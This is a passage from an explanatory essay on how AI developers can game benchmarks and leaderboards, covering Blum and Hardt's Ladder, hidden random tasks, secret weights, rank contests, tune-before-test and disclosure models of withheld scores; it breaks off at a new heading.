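In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard for developers that submit many times and learn from each score. Such a developer can combine its attempts to score higher than the luckiest of them. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An attacker that knows nothing about the subject submits 400 random answer sheets and keeps those that score above 50%. It then answers each question as the majority of those sheets did. The combined sheet will score about 57%, although the attacker would still average 50% on new questions.

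The Ladder works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a step, such as 1 point, and scores the first submission.
2. It scores each later submission privately and compares the result with the best published score so far.
3. If the new result is better by more than the step, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

If the best score is 80%, a submission that earns 80.7% leaves it unchanged, and one that earns 81.4% raises it to 81%. The attacker learns only which of its random sheets set a record, so it can no longer tell which ones scored above 50%. Even without a minimum step, 400 random sheets would set only about seven records.

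Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error stays small on a large enough test, however the developer chooses its submissions. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the gap between the published best score and the true accuracy of the best submission is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error under attack can grow with √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* questions, so four times as many submissions can double it. The same increase barely changes the Ladder's error bound. But the Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 questions and 27 submissions, even the best step size guarantees only that the error is below about 39 points with 95% probability. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take roughly 250,000 questions. These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder did much better in Blum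 and Hardt's simulated attack, where its bias was small on 4,000 answers.

With a step of 1 point, the Ladder leaves most of the 3.6-point gain from choosing the best of 27 variants, because the final published score is always within a point of the highest result. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if developers choose all their models before seeing a score.

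They also offer a version that needs no fixed step, in which each new submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the top ten hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, but not how much gaming it would prevent.

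### What later work found

A developer with several accounts can get more information out of the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It still concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) found a weakness that matters more for current AI benchmarks, many of which report a separate score for each task. A submission that doesn't improve the overall score may still be the best on some combination of tasks, so the evaluator has more records to announce and the developer learns more. In the worst case, the number of questions required grows exponentially with the number of tasks, up to the number needed to answer every query accurately.

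They tested this on past results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack built thousands of "routers", which randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models, and then combined the routers that received favourable feedback from the leaderboard. The combined router came first on the questions it had attacked but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average when the leaderboard announced only records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when it published the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task.

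A minimum step helped much more when the leaderboard announced only overall records. On HELM Capabilities, one of the four benchmarks, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the share of false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% in that case, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than the 27 variants in Meta's case. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Their result gives evaluators another reason, besides Ball's, to publish a single combined score, but readers who care about only one task would lose the information they need.

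Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a 2019 study that compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Allouah and Duchi report that the study found little severe overfitting. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule. But Kaggle bases its final ranking on separate questions, so participants gain little by inflating their public scores. An AI developer that advertises its public score has a much stronger incentive to inflate it.

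### Which measures depend on secrecy

A compressed scale would reduce gaming if readers didn't notice the compression, because they would keep giving scores the same weight. They could discover it, though, by comparing scores with the models' later performance. Ball points out that hiding the weights in a combined score may improve accuracy if it lowers every developer's reward for gaming equally. But if developers guess differently about the weights, they will game by different amounts, which could make readers' estimates less accurate.

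Other measures work even when everyone knows the rule, as long as the evaluator keeps certain data hidden. Keeping data hidden can be difficult, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed.

| Measure | Does it work if everyone knows the rule? | What has to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deduction or compressed scale | No | The rule itself |
| Secret weights in a combined score | No, and secrecy may backfire | The rule itself |
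| Combined score with announced weights | Yes | The separate results |
| Fresh noise at every submission | No, if developers can resubmit | Secrecy doesn't help, because repeated tests reveal the noise |
| One noise draw per developer | Yes, but selection among variants continues | The amount drawn |
| Limit on submissions | Yes, if developers can't use extra accounts | The questions and answers |
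| Publishing every attempt | Yes, if it covers private trials | The questions and answers, if private trials can't be monitored |
| The Ladder | Yes, against learning from repeated scores, with one account and one overall score | The answers |
| Fresh final test | Yes | The final questions and answers |

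## Do random hidden tasks or equal preparation remove the incentive to game?

Hiding the questions stops a developer from memorising the answers, but the developer can still train only for the kinds of task it expects on the test. An evaluator can make it hard to predict which tasks it will use. It can also give every model the same practice before the test, so that any extra practice a developer provides adds little.

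### Why a fixed public task set rewards narrow training

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others, because large developers build their own private tests. Training makes the AI model better at the tasks it covers, so it counts as gaming only when it neglects other tasks that matter.

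Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test four of them. The developer has 100 units of training effort, and its score on a task is ten times the square root of the effort it spends there. If the evaluator announces its four tasks, the developer spends 25 units on each and scores 50 on those four and zero on the other six. The published score is 50, but the average over all ten tasks is 20. If the developer had spread its effort evenly, it would have scored about 31.6 on every task, giving users a better model but lowering the published score by about 18 points.

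Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is unaware of some tasks that matter, then for any fixed set of test tasks there are possible circumstances in which the developer with the highest score has built a worse model than it could have. This is a worst-case result. If training for the four tasks happened to improve the other six equally, testing only four would do no harm.

### One hidden task drawn at random

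Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks secret, draws one at random after the developer has finished training, and publishes the score on that task. The developer's best plan depends on what it thinks the evaluator might test. If it considers all ten tasks equally likely, it spends 10 units on each and expects to score 31.6. The hidden draw then leads the developer to train for six tasks that the evaluator doesn't know about.

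Drawing hidden tasks at random works only while the developer is unsure, or wrong, about what the evaluator knows. A developer that has worked out which four tasks the evaluator holds will train for those four regardless of the draw. The draw also can't make a developer train for tasks that the developer hasn't thought of.

Truong and colleagues put a limit on how much quality is lost when the developer's beliefs don't match what matters to society:

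$$\max_{\theta} u(\theta) - u(\theta^M) \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

Here θ (theta) stands for a possible AI model, and *u*(θ) is its average score over all tasks, weighted by their importance. The left side is the gap between the best model the developer could have built and θᴹ, the one it built. *B* is the largest difference the choice of model can make to the score on any single task. The importance of each task is μ (mu), and π̃ (pi with a tilde) is the probability the developer assigns to each task being drawn. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π̃. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no task in common.

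In the example, *B* is 100, because a developer could score anything from 0 to 100 on a given task.

| Probability the developer gives to the evaluator's four tasks | TV | Average score over all ten tasks | Actual loss | Largest loss the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 240 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 160 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 31.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 40% (all ten equally likely) | 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |

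The loss can't exceed *B*, so the formula isn't useful once TV is above 0.25. It is mainly useful for the last row, where a developer with an accurate view of what matters builds the best model it can. The evaluator can't observe the developer's beliefs, so it can't tell which row applies.

### What the developer learns from repeated rounds

A score based on a single task is very noisy. If a model's scores on the evaluator's tasks have variance σ², its average score on *k* randomly drawn tasks has variance of about σ²/*k*, provided the evaluator holds many more than *k* tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a model's score on one task is typically 20 points away from its average across all the tasks, compared with 4 points for a score from 25 tasks and 2 points for a score from 100.

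But every task that the evaluator uses also shows the developer what the evaluator holds. In the repeated version of the model, the developer starts with an accurate view of what matters and revises it after each round. After *t* rounds it has seen *kt* tasks, and it gives what it has seen a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of possible tasks. In the ten-task example, suppose the draws have fallen evenly on the evaluator's four tasks. After 12 rounds, the position is as follows:

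| Tasks per round | Weight on what the developer has seen | Average score over all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 71% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 83% | 22.2 |

The average started at 31.6 and is falling toward 20, the result with four public tasks. Using more tasks per round makes each score more reliable but also brings the average to 20 sooner.

Truong and colleagues guarantee that the loss in this case is at most 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). This bound becomes uninformative once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist. With 400 possible tasks, that takes about 133 rounds at one task per round, but only seven at 20 tasks per round.

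### Correcting the evaluator's coverage

The developer's knowledge of what will be tested does harm only because the evaluator's tasks are a poor sample of what matters. If the evaluator tested everything in proportion to its importance, a developer that knew this would train for exactly the right things.

An evaluator can find gaps in its tests from users' reports of failures that no benchmark predicted, or by auditing which languages and types of reasoning the tests cover. In the model, the evaluator discovers one gap per round, usually a large one, and moves a fraction ρ (rho, used for other things earlier) of its testing to tasks around that gap. The developer's older observations then go out of date, so its useful knowledge levels off at about *k*/ρ tasks. What the developer does learn is closer to what society wants.

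Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind prevents memorisation, but a developer can still game the evaluation by specialising in that kind of question. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks monthly from recent sources, and the model suggests that these updates will stay useful only if the range of tasks also changes.

Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the number of tasks per round that minimises

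$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k}{\rho N + k},$$

where the first term is the noise in the score and the second is the developer's opportunity to specialise. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, there are 400 possible tasks, and the evaluator corrects a tenth of its coverage in each round. The best *k* is then about 1.3. A score from so few tasks would typically be off by more than 17 percentage points, which few buyers would accept. The formula gives this answer because it adds a variance to a loss of quality as if one unit of each were equally bad. Its more dependable implication is that an evaluator that corrects its coverage faster can afford to use more tasks.

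### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

To test these predictions, Truong and colleagues built a simulation from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They took 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions and fitted a statistical model in which eight underlying skills explain which models answer which questions correctly. They then made a pool of 400 tasks, each needing its own mix of skills. Four of the eight skills were hidden, and the simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used none of them. The simulated developer had a fixed budget of ability to divide among all eight skills.

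With public tasks, the developer's model fell well short of the best possible one, however many tasks the evaluator published. With one hidden random task, the model came close to the best possible one only if the developer knew of all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks. Knowing of many skills but practising on few tasks, or practising on many tasks in only a few skills, left most of the gap.

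In the repeated version, which ran for 200 rounds, the loss kept growing without correction, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of its coverage per round, the loss rose at first and then shrank. The results were worst when the evaluator used many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues note is the default for many benchmarks.

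Only the mixes of skills come from real data. The developer is simulated and responds exactly as the theory assumes. The fixed budget also means that any gain in one skill requires a loss in another. In practice, training in one skill may improve others, which would make narrow training less harmful. The correction rates may be optimistic too. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

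### Hiding the weights instead of the tasks

An evaluator can also tell developers what the tasks are but hide how much each will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse this approach for employers and workers in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. The employer announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, and the worker has to divide their effort before learning which set applies. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies the paper's argument to benchmarks.

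Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between mathematics and programming. It gains 1.1 points per unit in mathematics and 1 point per unit in programming, but the evaluator doesn't know which is its stronger subject. If the evaluator announces that each subject counts for half the score, the developer puts everything into mathematics and scores 55. It would have scored 52.5 by splitting its effort evenly.

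Now suppose one subject will count for 80% and the other for 20%, with equal chances either way. If the developer puts everything into mathematics, it scores 88 or 22, still 55 on average. If it splits evenly, it scores 54 or 51, which averages 52.5. A developer that cares only about the average will still specialise, but one that dislikes risk may give up 2.5 points on average to avoid a possible 22.

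Ederer and colleagues find that hidden weights can work better than the best announced scheme when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about the worker's strengths. An evaluator that knew the developer's strengths could announce weights that offset them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, by contrast, the developer is indifferent to risk. It spreads its effort in the ten-task example because effort on each task has diminishing returns.

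A large AI company with many products may not mind the risk of one bad benchmark result, but a start-up whose fundraising depends on its next score probably would. Hidden weights also spread effort only among the tasks the evaluator already measures, so they don't help with the six tasks it doesn't know about.

### What outsiders lose when a benchmark is private

Truong and colleagues illustrate the case for privacy with an early test of GPT-4. The model solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The older problems and their solutions had been online for longer, so memorisation is the likely explanation, unless the recent problems were much harder.

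Keeping a benchmark private also has drawbacks. If outsiders can't see the questions, they can't tell whether a test presented as a measure of general intelligence mostly measures programming. They also can't find faulty questions, which even experts write, as Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath showed. A company that runs a private benchmark may also sell access or advice to the developers it ranks, and readers can't check whether it favours those clients.

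Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private while publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it measures this. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American college admission test. It keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps its face-recognition test data secret, often even after a test is over, and publishes detailed results. Scale AI keeps the data for its SEAL leaderboards private but discloses less about their design. HELM offers little protection against training on its questions because everything in it is public.

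A private AI benchmark is harder to keep secret than the SAT. A student remembers a few questions at most. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send it every question, and the developer can keep a copy. A task may therefore no longer be secret after one test, even if the evaluator never publishes it.

The comparison of these benchmarks is based on case studies and the researchers' own ratings of privacy and trust. It shows what evaluators give up by hiding different parts of a test, but it doesn't measure how much gaming occurs on each benchmark.

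### When developers compete for rank

In the models so far, a developer's reward depends on its score. On a leaderboard, a developer may care more about its rank, and a tiny improvement can be worth a great deal if it moves the developer's model up a place. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies this competition. Each developer knows the quality of every model, but the evaluator doesn't. Developers simultaneously choose how much benchmark-specific training to add, and each receives a reward for its rank minus the cost of that training.

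Suppose one model scores 82% without special preparation and another scores 80%. First place is worth $10 million, second place is worth $4 million, and each extra point costs $1 million. If neither developer prepares, the weaker one can spend just over $2 million to take first place, which is worth $6 million more than second. The stronger developer can then retake the lead with a little training, and the two can keep outbidding each other. Once the stronger model reaches 86%, overtaking it would cost the weaker developer more than $6 million, so the weaker developer does best to stop preparing. The stronger developer then no longer needs to prepare either, so it stops too, and both are back where they started.

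Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever, for at least one pair of neighbours on the leaderboard,

$$c(e_r) < R_{r-1} - R_r.$$

*R*ᵣ is the reward for rank *r*, *e*ᵣ is the least extra training the model at that rank needs to pass the one above it, and *c* is the cost of the training. If overtaking costs less than the gap in rewards, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning that whatever fixed amounts of training the developers choose, at least one would gain by changing its amount.

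If overtaking costs at least as much as the reward gap for every pair, then in the only such equilibrium nobody does any extra training and the ranking matches quality. The developer in last place gains nothing from training that doesn't raise its rank, so it stops. The developer above it then no longer needs extra training to stay ahead, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to first place. This assumes that ties don't favour the weaker model, that extra training has diminishing returns, and that the weaker model's disadvantage doesn't shrink at higher scores.

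In the example, cutting the value of first place to $5.5 million would end the contest, because nobody would pay $2 million to gain $1.5 million. The theorem in *Leaderboard Incentives* implies that large gaps in reward between ranks cause such contests, especially when models are so close together that overtaking takes little effort. Chen and colleagues expect this on benchmarks where the leading models all score near the maximum, and on very hard ones where they all do badly. One passage of the paper attributes these contests to rewards that are too flat, which contradicts the theorem.

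The abstract, which also appears on the ICML conference's page for *Leaderboard Incentives*, says that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers only pure strategies, however, and developers could also choose their training levels at random. In the example with a $6 million gap, there is an equilibrium of this kind:

| | Stronger developer | Weaker developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing no extra training | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
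| Spending otherwise, with every amount in the range equally likely | $0 to $4 million | $2 million to $6 million |
| Average spending | $1.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Chance of first place | 56% | 44% |

Neither developer can do better by changing only its own plan. The weaker developer breaks even on average, and the stronger one ends up $4 million worse off than if neither had prepared. The wrong model ranks first 44% of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that the ranking will be correct if developers settle on definite training levels, but the example shows that it can be wrong when they randomise.

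### Giving every model the same preparation

An evaluator can make it harder for a developer to overtake its rivals, though it usually can't change how much first place is worth. In tune-before-test, a protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same task data before scoring it. A developer gains less from having already trained its model on similar tasks, because rival models now get similar training. Further training also improves scores less, since all the models are closer to the best scores they can reach.

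Chen and colleagues prove that more of this equal preparation never makes overtaking easier. Once the evaluator has done enough of it to make overtaking unprofitable for every neighbouring pair, there is an equilibrium in which no developer adds training of its own.

They estimated how much preparation this might take using Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy and calculated the least extra training that would let any of the models pass the one above it.

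Without equal preparation, 18 extra steps (144 examples) were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of equal preparation, changing it would take an estimated 384,668 extra steps, based on the curves.

The figure of 384,668 steps is extrapolated from curves fitted to 3,000 training steps, about 128 times beyond the data. Close to a model's maximum score the curve is almost flat, so a slightly different estimate of the maximum could change the figure enormously, or imply that the smaller model would never catch up. The experiment is good evidence that equal preparation makes overtaking harder for these models, but weak evidence of how much harder.

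It also compares models from a single family and treats size as the measure of quality. Chen and colleagues chose one family because they could assume that its members had received about the same earlier training. Models on a real leaderboard have received different earlier training, and the protocol is supposed to remove that difference.

The evaluator might need far fewer than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for the pair of models they judged hardest to stabilise, about four steps would deter overtaking even if the higher rank were worth 1,000 steps of training. This estimate also relies on the fitted curves, and the formula behind it holds only up to a constant factor.

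Equal preparation could help both readers who want an estimate of quality and those who look only at ranks. In Frankel and Kartik's model, it would lower *m*, the test's manipulability. Halving *m* in the running example would raise the equilibrium weight on the score from 0.682 to about 0.848 and reduce readers' typical mistake from 5.6 points to 3.9. Unlike added noise, equal preparation would make the score more informative while reducing gaming.

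The protocol measures how good a model is after tuning, but a firm that plans to use the model as supplied may care more about the untuned score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning can blur the difference between a model's general ability and its ability to adapt. Equal preparation also doesn't erase memorised answers, so the evaluator still has to keep the test questions out of developers' training data.

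### Contests on new tasks

A contest can prevent memorisation by setting a task that nobody has seen. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends competitions, such as those on Kaggle, in which independent teams attempt the same problem during a limited period. These competitions continually supply new tasks, and because the teams work in parallel, no team can train on solutions that others have already published.

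Contestants may still find ways to score well without solving the problem the organiser cares about. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), first circulated as *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, models a contestant who divides effort between creative and mechanistic work. Creative work pays off more for able contestants, while mechanistic work raises anyone's score. In one of the paper's examples, a contestant making predictions about people does creative work by extracting titles such as "Doctor" from their names as a clue to age and status. Taking the logarithm of a variable is mechanistic work.

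Each contestant is rewarded for both its rank and its score. In equilibrium, more able contestants score at least as well on average as less able ones. The weakest contestants respond to the competition only by doing more mechanistic work than they would alone, which the paper calls performance manipulation. More able contestants also do more creative work.

This game always has a pure-strategy equilibrium, unlike the one in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Contestants don't know each other's ability, and luck affects their scores, so none can calculate exactly how much effort would put it just ahead of a rival. A little more effort slightly raises the chance of a better rank. Real leaderboards probably lie between these cases, since developers can see rivals' published scores but not their upcoming models.

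*Performance Manipulation* also finds that a more skewed set of prizes reduces the share of contestants who manipulate. Chen and colleagues' model favours small gaps between ranks, but the two models make different assumptions about effort. All the extra effort in Chen and colleagues' model is benchmark-specific, so a bigger prize produces only waste, while in *Performance Manipulation* it also produces creative work.

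An organiser with a fixed budget can't use this result to decide whether to give all the money to the winner. One set of prizes counts as more skewed than another only if the gap between every pair of neighbouring ranks is at least as large. Doubling all the prizes meets this condition, but replacing prizes of $6,000 and $4,000 with a single prize of $10,000 does not, because the gap between second and third place shrinks. Larger gaps also lead contestants who do only mechanistic work to aim for higher scores, so there may be fewer manipulators, each manipulating more.

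Better AI tools make the contest a worse test of ability. They make mechanistic work more productive, and beyond some point even the most able contestants stop doing creative work. Everyone then performs equally well on average, and the ranking depends only on luck. The paper's remedy is to set tasks on which routine methods achieve little, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar system.

The evidence comes from 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. The researchers used a language model to classify the techniques in about 1,500 contestants' programs as creative or mechanistic, and report that the data support their predictions. But only about 3% of the entries had public code, and contestants who share their programs may differ from those who don't. The researchers also used Kaggle's rating of coding skill as a measure of ability, and that rating depends on votes for the programs a contestant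 has shared. The contests ended before today's AI tools existed, so they can't show whether such tools have made rankings less informative.

### Secrecy, fresh tasks or access to the model

These designs discourage different kinds of gaming and make different demands on the evaluator:

| Design | What it discourages | What the evaluator needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hidden tasks | Training only for known tasks | Secret tasks, and developers that are unsure what they cover | Developers work out the evaluator's range |
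| Random tasks with corrected coverage | The same, over many rounds | A steady supply of new kinds of task | Developers learn faster than the evaluator corrects |
| Hidden weights | Neglecting some of the measured tasks | Secrecy about which weights will apply | Developers don't mind risk |
| Tune-before-test | Extra practice on the benchmark's kind of task | Training data, and permission to train every model | Models have memorised the answers, or the benchmark omits important tasks |
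| Contests on new tasks | Memorising questions and answers | A new problem for each contest | Routine methods score as well as good ideas |

Tune-before-test requires the least secrecy. Developers may know the protocol, the type of task and even the training data, as long as the test questions stay hidden. But the evaluator needs suitable training data, and most current language-model benchmarks supply only test questions. The evaluator must also be able to train the models, which is straightforward when a developer has released the model's weights. Otherwise the developer must hand over the weights, offer a training service, or do the tuning itself, in which case readers must trust that it followed the protocol.

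An evaluator could combine the two main approaches by drawing a hidden task at random and then tuning every model on data for that task. Developers would have a reason to train broadly and little reason to practise for any one task. However, the evaluator would need training data for every task it might draw, and it could keep the drawn task from the developer only by tuning the model on its own computers. If it could reach the model only over the internet, it would reveal the task as soon as it started tuning, and would need a new task for the next round.

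## Do disclosure rules make developers reveal bad results?

A disclosure rule requires developers to publish certain results or details, without changing the test itself. In the simplest economic model, such a rule is unnecessary because readers assume the worst about any developer that stays silent. In practice, readers often can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result, and many readers are too trusting.

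### How unravelling works

Suppose developers' scores on a benchmark are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. It wants readers to think its score is as high as possible.

Suppose that at first only developers with scores of 90 or more publish. The others lie between 0 and 90, so readers estimate a silent developer's score at 45. Every silent developer above 45 would then do better to publish. Once they do, the remaining silent developers average 22.5, so those above 22.5 publish too, and readers' estimate for the rest falls to about 11. This process, called unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

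Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the same argument for students' grades and proves that the process can't stop halfway. If every developer below some cutoff stayed silent, their average score would be lower than the cutoff, so a developer just below it would gain by publishing.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misstate them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that the withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Such a buyer is equally sceptical of vague claims, so a developer that announces "over 60%" when it could give the exact figure should expect a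 sceptical reader to assume 60%.

Unravelling happens only if readers can check a result, publishing is free, readers know that the developer has a result, and they treat silence with suspicion. Scores that nobody can rerun don't meet the first condition.

Developers also usually give something up by publishing. They may have to pay for outside verification, or reveal to rivals how they got the score. Suppose this is as bad for a developer as a 10-point drop in readers' estimate of its score. If everyone below a cutoff *T* stays silent, readers estimate silent developers at *T*/2, and the developer at the cutoff is indifferent when *T* − 10 = *T*/2. The cutoff is therefore 20, and a fifth of developers stay silent. If publishing is as bad as a drop of 50 points or more, nobody publishes. Readers' estimates average 50 in every case, so developers as a group gain nothing from what they give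 up to publish. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose.

Disclosure can also harm people other than the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that publishing details of a model's safeguards, and of how the developer tests them, could show attackers the safeguards' weaknesses. It also says developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal inadequate safeguards. A developer can therefore cite security as a reason to withhold results that would also make it look bad.

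### When readers don't know who has a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as profit forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

Suppose 80% of developers have a test result, and the other 20% haven't run the test. The untested developers would average 50 if they did. Let *t* be the score, as a share of 100, below which tested developers stay silent. Silent developers then consist of the untested 20% and a further 0.8*t* whose scores average *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and silence, so *t* must equal readers' estimate for silence:

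$$t = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8t \times \frac{t}{2}}{0.2 + 0.8t}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.8t^2 + 0.4t = 0.2.$$

The solution is *t* ≈ 0.31. Of every 100 developers, about 55 publish, 25 hide a score below 31, and 20 have nothing to publish. A developer that scored 10 gains 21 points by hiding its score, because readers can't tell it from an untested developer. Untested developers lose 19 points each on average because readers suspect them of hiding a low score.

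The same calculation for other shares of tested developers gives:

| Developers that have a result | Cutoff, and readers' estimate for silence | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

When a few developers are untested, many others can hide their results. In the last row, one developer in 100 is untested, and nine others hide their results.

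Companies seem to withhold less than this. In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fitted a more elaborate version of Dye's model to companies' annual profit forecasts. They estimate that managers face some obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time, and that those who have information withhold it 17% of the time. With the same rate of obstacles, the simple model above would predict that they withhold it 37% of the time. When a company is silent, its managers have information 24% of the time, and their strategic silence raises investors' uncertainty about profits by only 3%.

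One reason may be that managers care about more than today's share price. Smith points out that they often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) allows for such motives by giving each sender a private cost or benefit from disclosure, and shows that readers' uncertainty about it can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically. An AI developer that has to publish similar results for every new model might value a reputation for candour, but a start-up that may not survive a bad launch has less reason to.

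A rule could reveal that a result exists without requiring anyone to publish a score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers several ways of publishing what outside evaluators find when they examine an AI developer. Under one of them, the public learns that an assessment took place but not what it found. The paper objects that this tells outsiders nothing about the findings. In Dye's model, however, it would be enough to put pressure on the developer to publish the findings, provided it is free to do so. Readers would know that a result existed and would take continued silence as bad news. Whether this works outside the model depends on how suspicious readers are.

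### Do people treat silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender has private information and decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver acts on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response to trusting receivers.

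In the benchmark example, a few trusting readers are enough to cause the same behaviour. Suppose every developer has a result, but a fifth of readers learn nothing from silence and estimate 50, while the others reason correctly. Developers who care about the average estimate will withhold results below about 17. The sceptical readers estimate a silent developer's result at 8, which is right on average, while the trusting readers' estimate is 42 points too high. If half of all readers are trusting, the cutoff rises to 33.

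Buyers of AI models rarely get feedback that would correct their judgments about undisclosed results. In an experiment, a receiver can learn after each round what the sender hid, but a withheld benchmark score may never become public. Professional investors and procurement teams may be more suspicious than laboratory participants, but they still need to notice that a score is missing.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews earlier research on ordinary markets and also concludes that unravelling is often incomplete. With voluntary nutrition labels, for instance, makers of healthier food disclose and makers of less healthy food often don't. Mandatory labels shift demand because shoppers can see the bad features too. The paper warns that developers can be just as selective about benchmark results and model cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests.

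### When the published result can also be inflated

The models above assume that whatever a developer publishes is true. In *Biased Voluntary Disclosure* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2010), managers choose both whether to disclose and how much to exaggerate, and exaggerating lowers their payoff by an amount that rises with the square of the exaggeration. Managers with no information still have to stay silent, because they can only exaggerate information they have.

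Their equations combine neatly with two earlier examples. Suppose 80% of developers have a result, each extra point of readers' estimate is worth $1 million, and inflating a score by *b* points costs $(*b*²/20) million. When every developer had to report a score, they all inflated by 10 points. When they can stay silent, the cutoff remains at 31, as it was with truthful scores, and inflation depends on how far a developer is above it:

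| True score | Published score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 0 |
| 33 | 38 | 5 |
| 39 | 47 | 8 |
| 45 | 54 | 9 |
| 70 | 80 | 10 |

The developer at 31 has no reason to exaggerate, because no developer with a lower score publishes. The one at 33 must publish a figure that developers with lower scores would not gain by copying. A developer with a true score of 30 could publish 38 and have readers take it for a 33, but it would lose the equivalent of 3.2 points by exaggerating and end up at 29.8, less than the 31 it gets by staying silent.

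Readers who know these costs can work back from each published score to the true one, so the ability to inflate scores wastes money without changing which developers stay silent. This holds only if all developers find it equally hard to inflate their scores. If some find it easier than others, readers can't recover the true scores exactly, for the same reason as in Fischer and Verrecchia's model. And if inflating scores costs nothing, published scores carry no information, so even a small cost of publishing keeps every developer silent.

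### When the number of attempts is hidden

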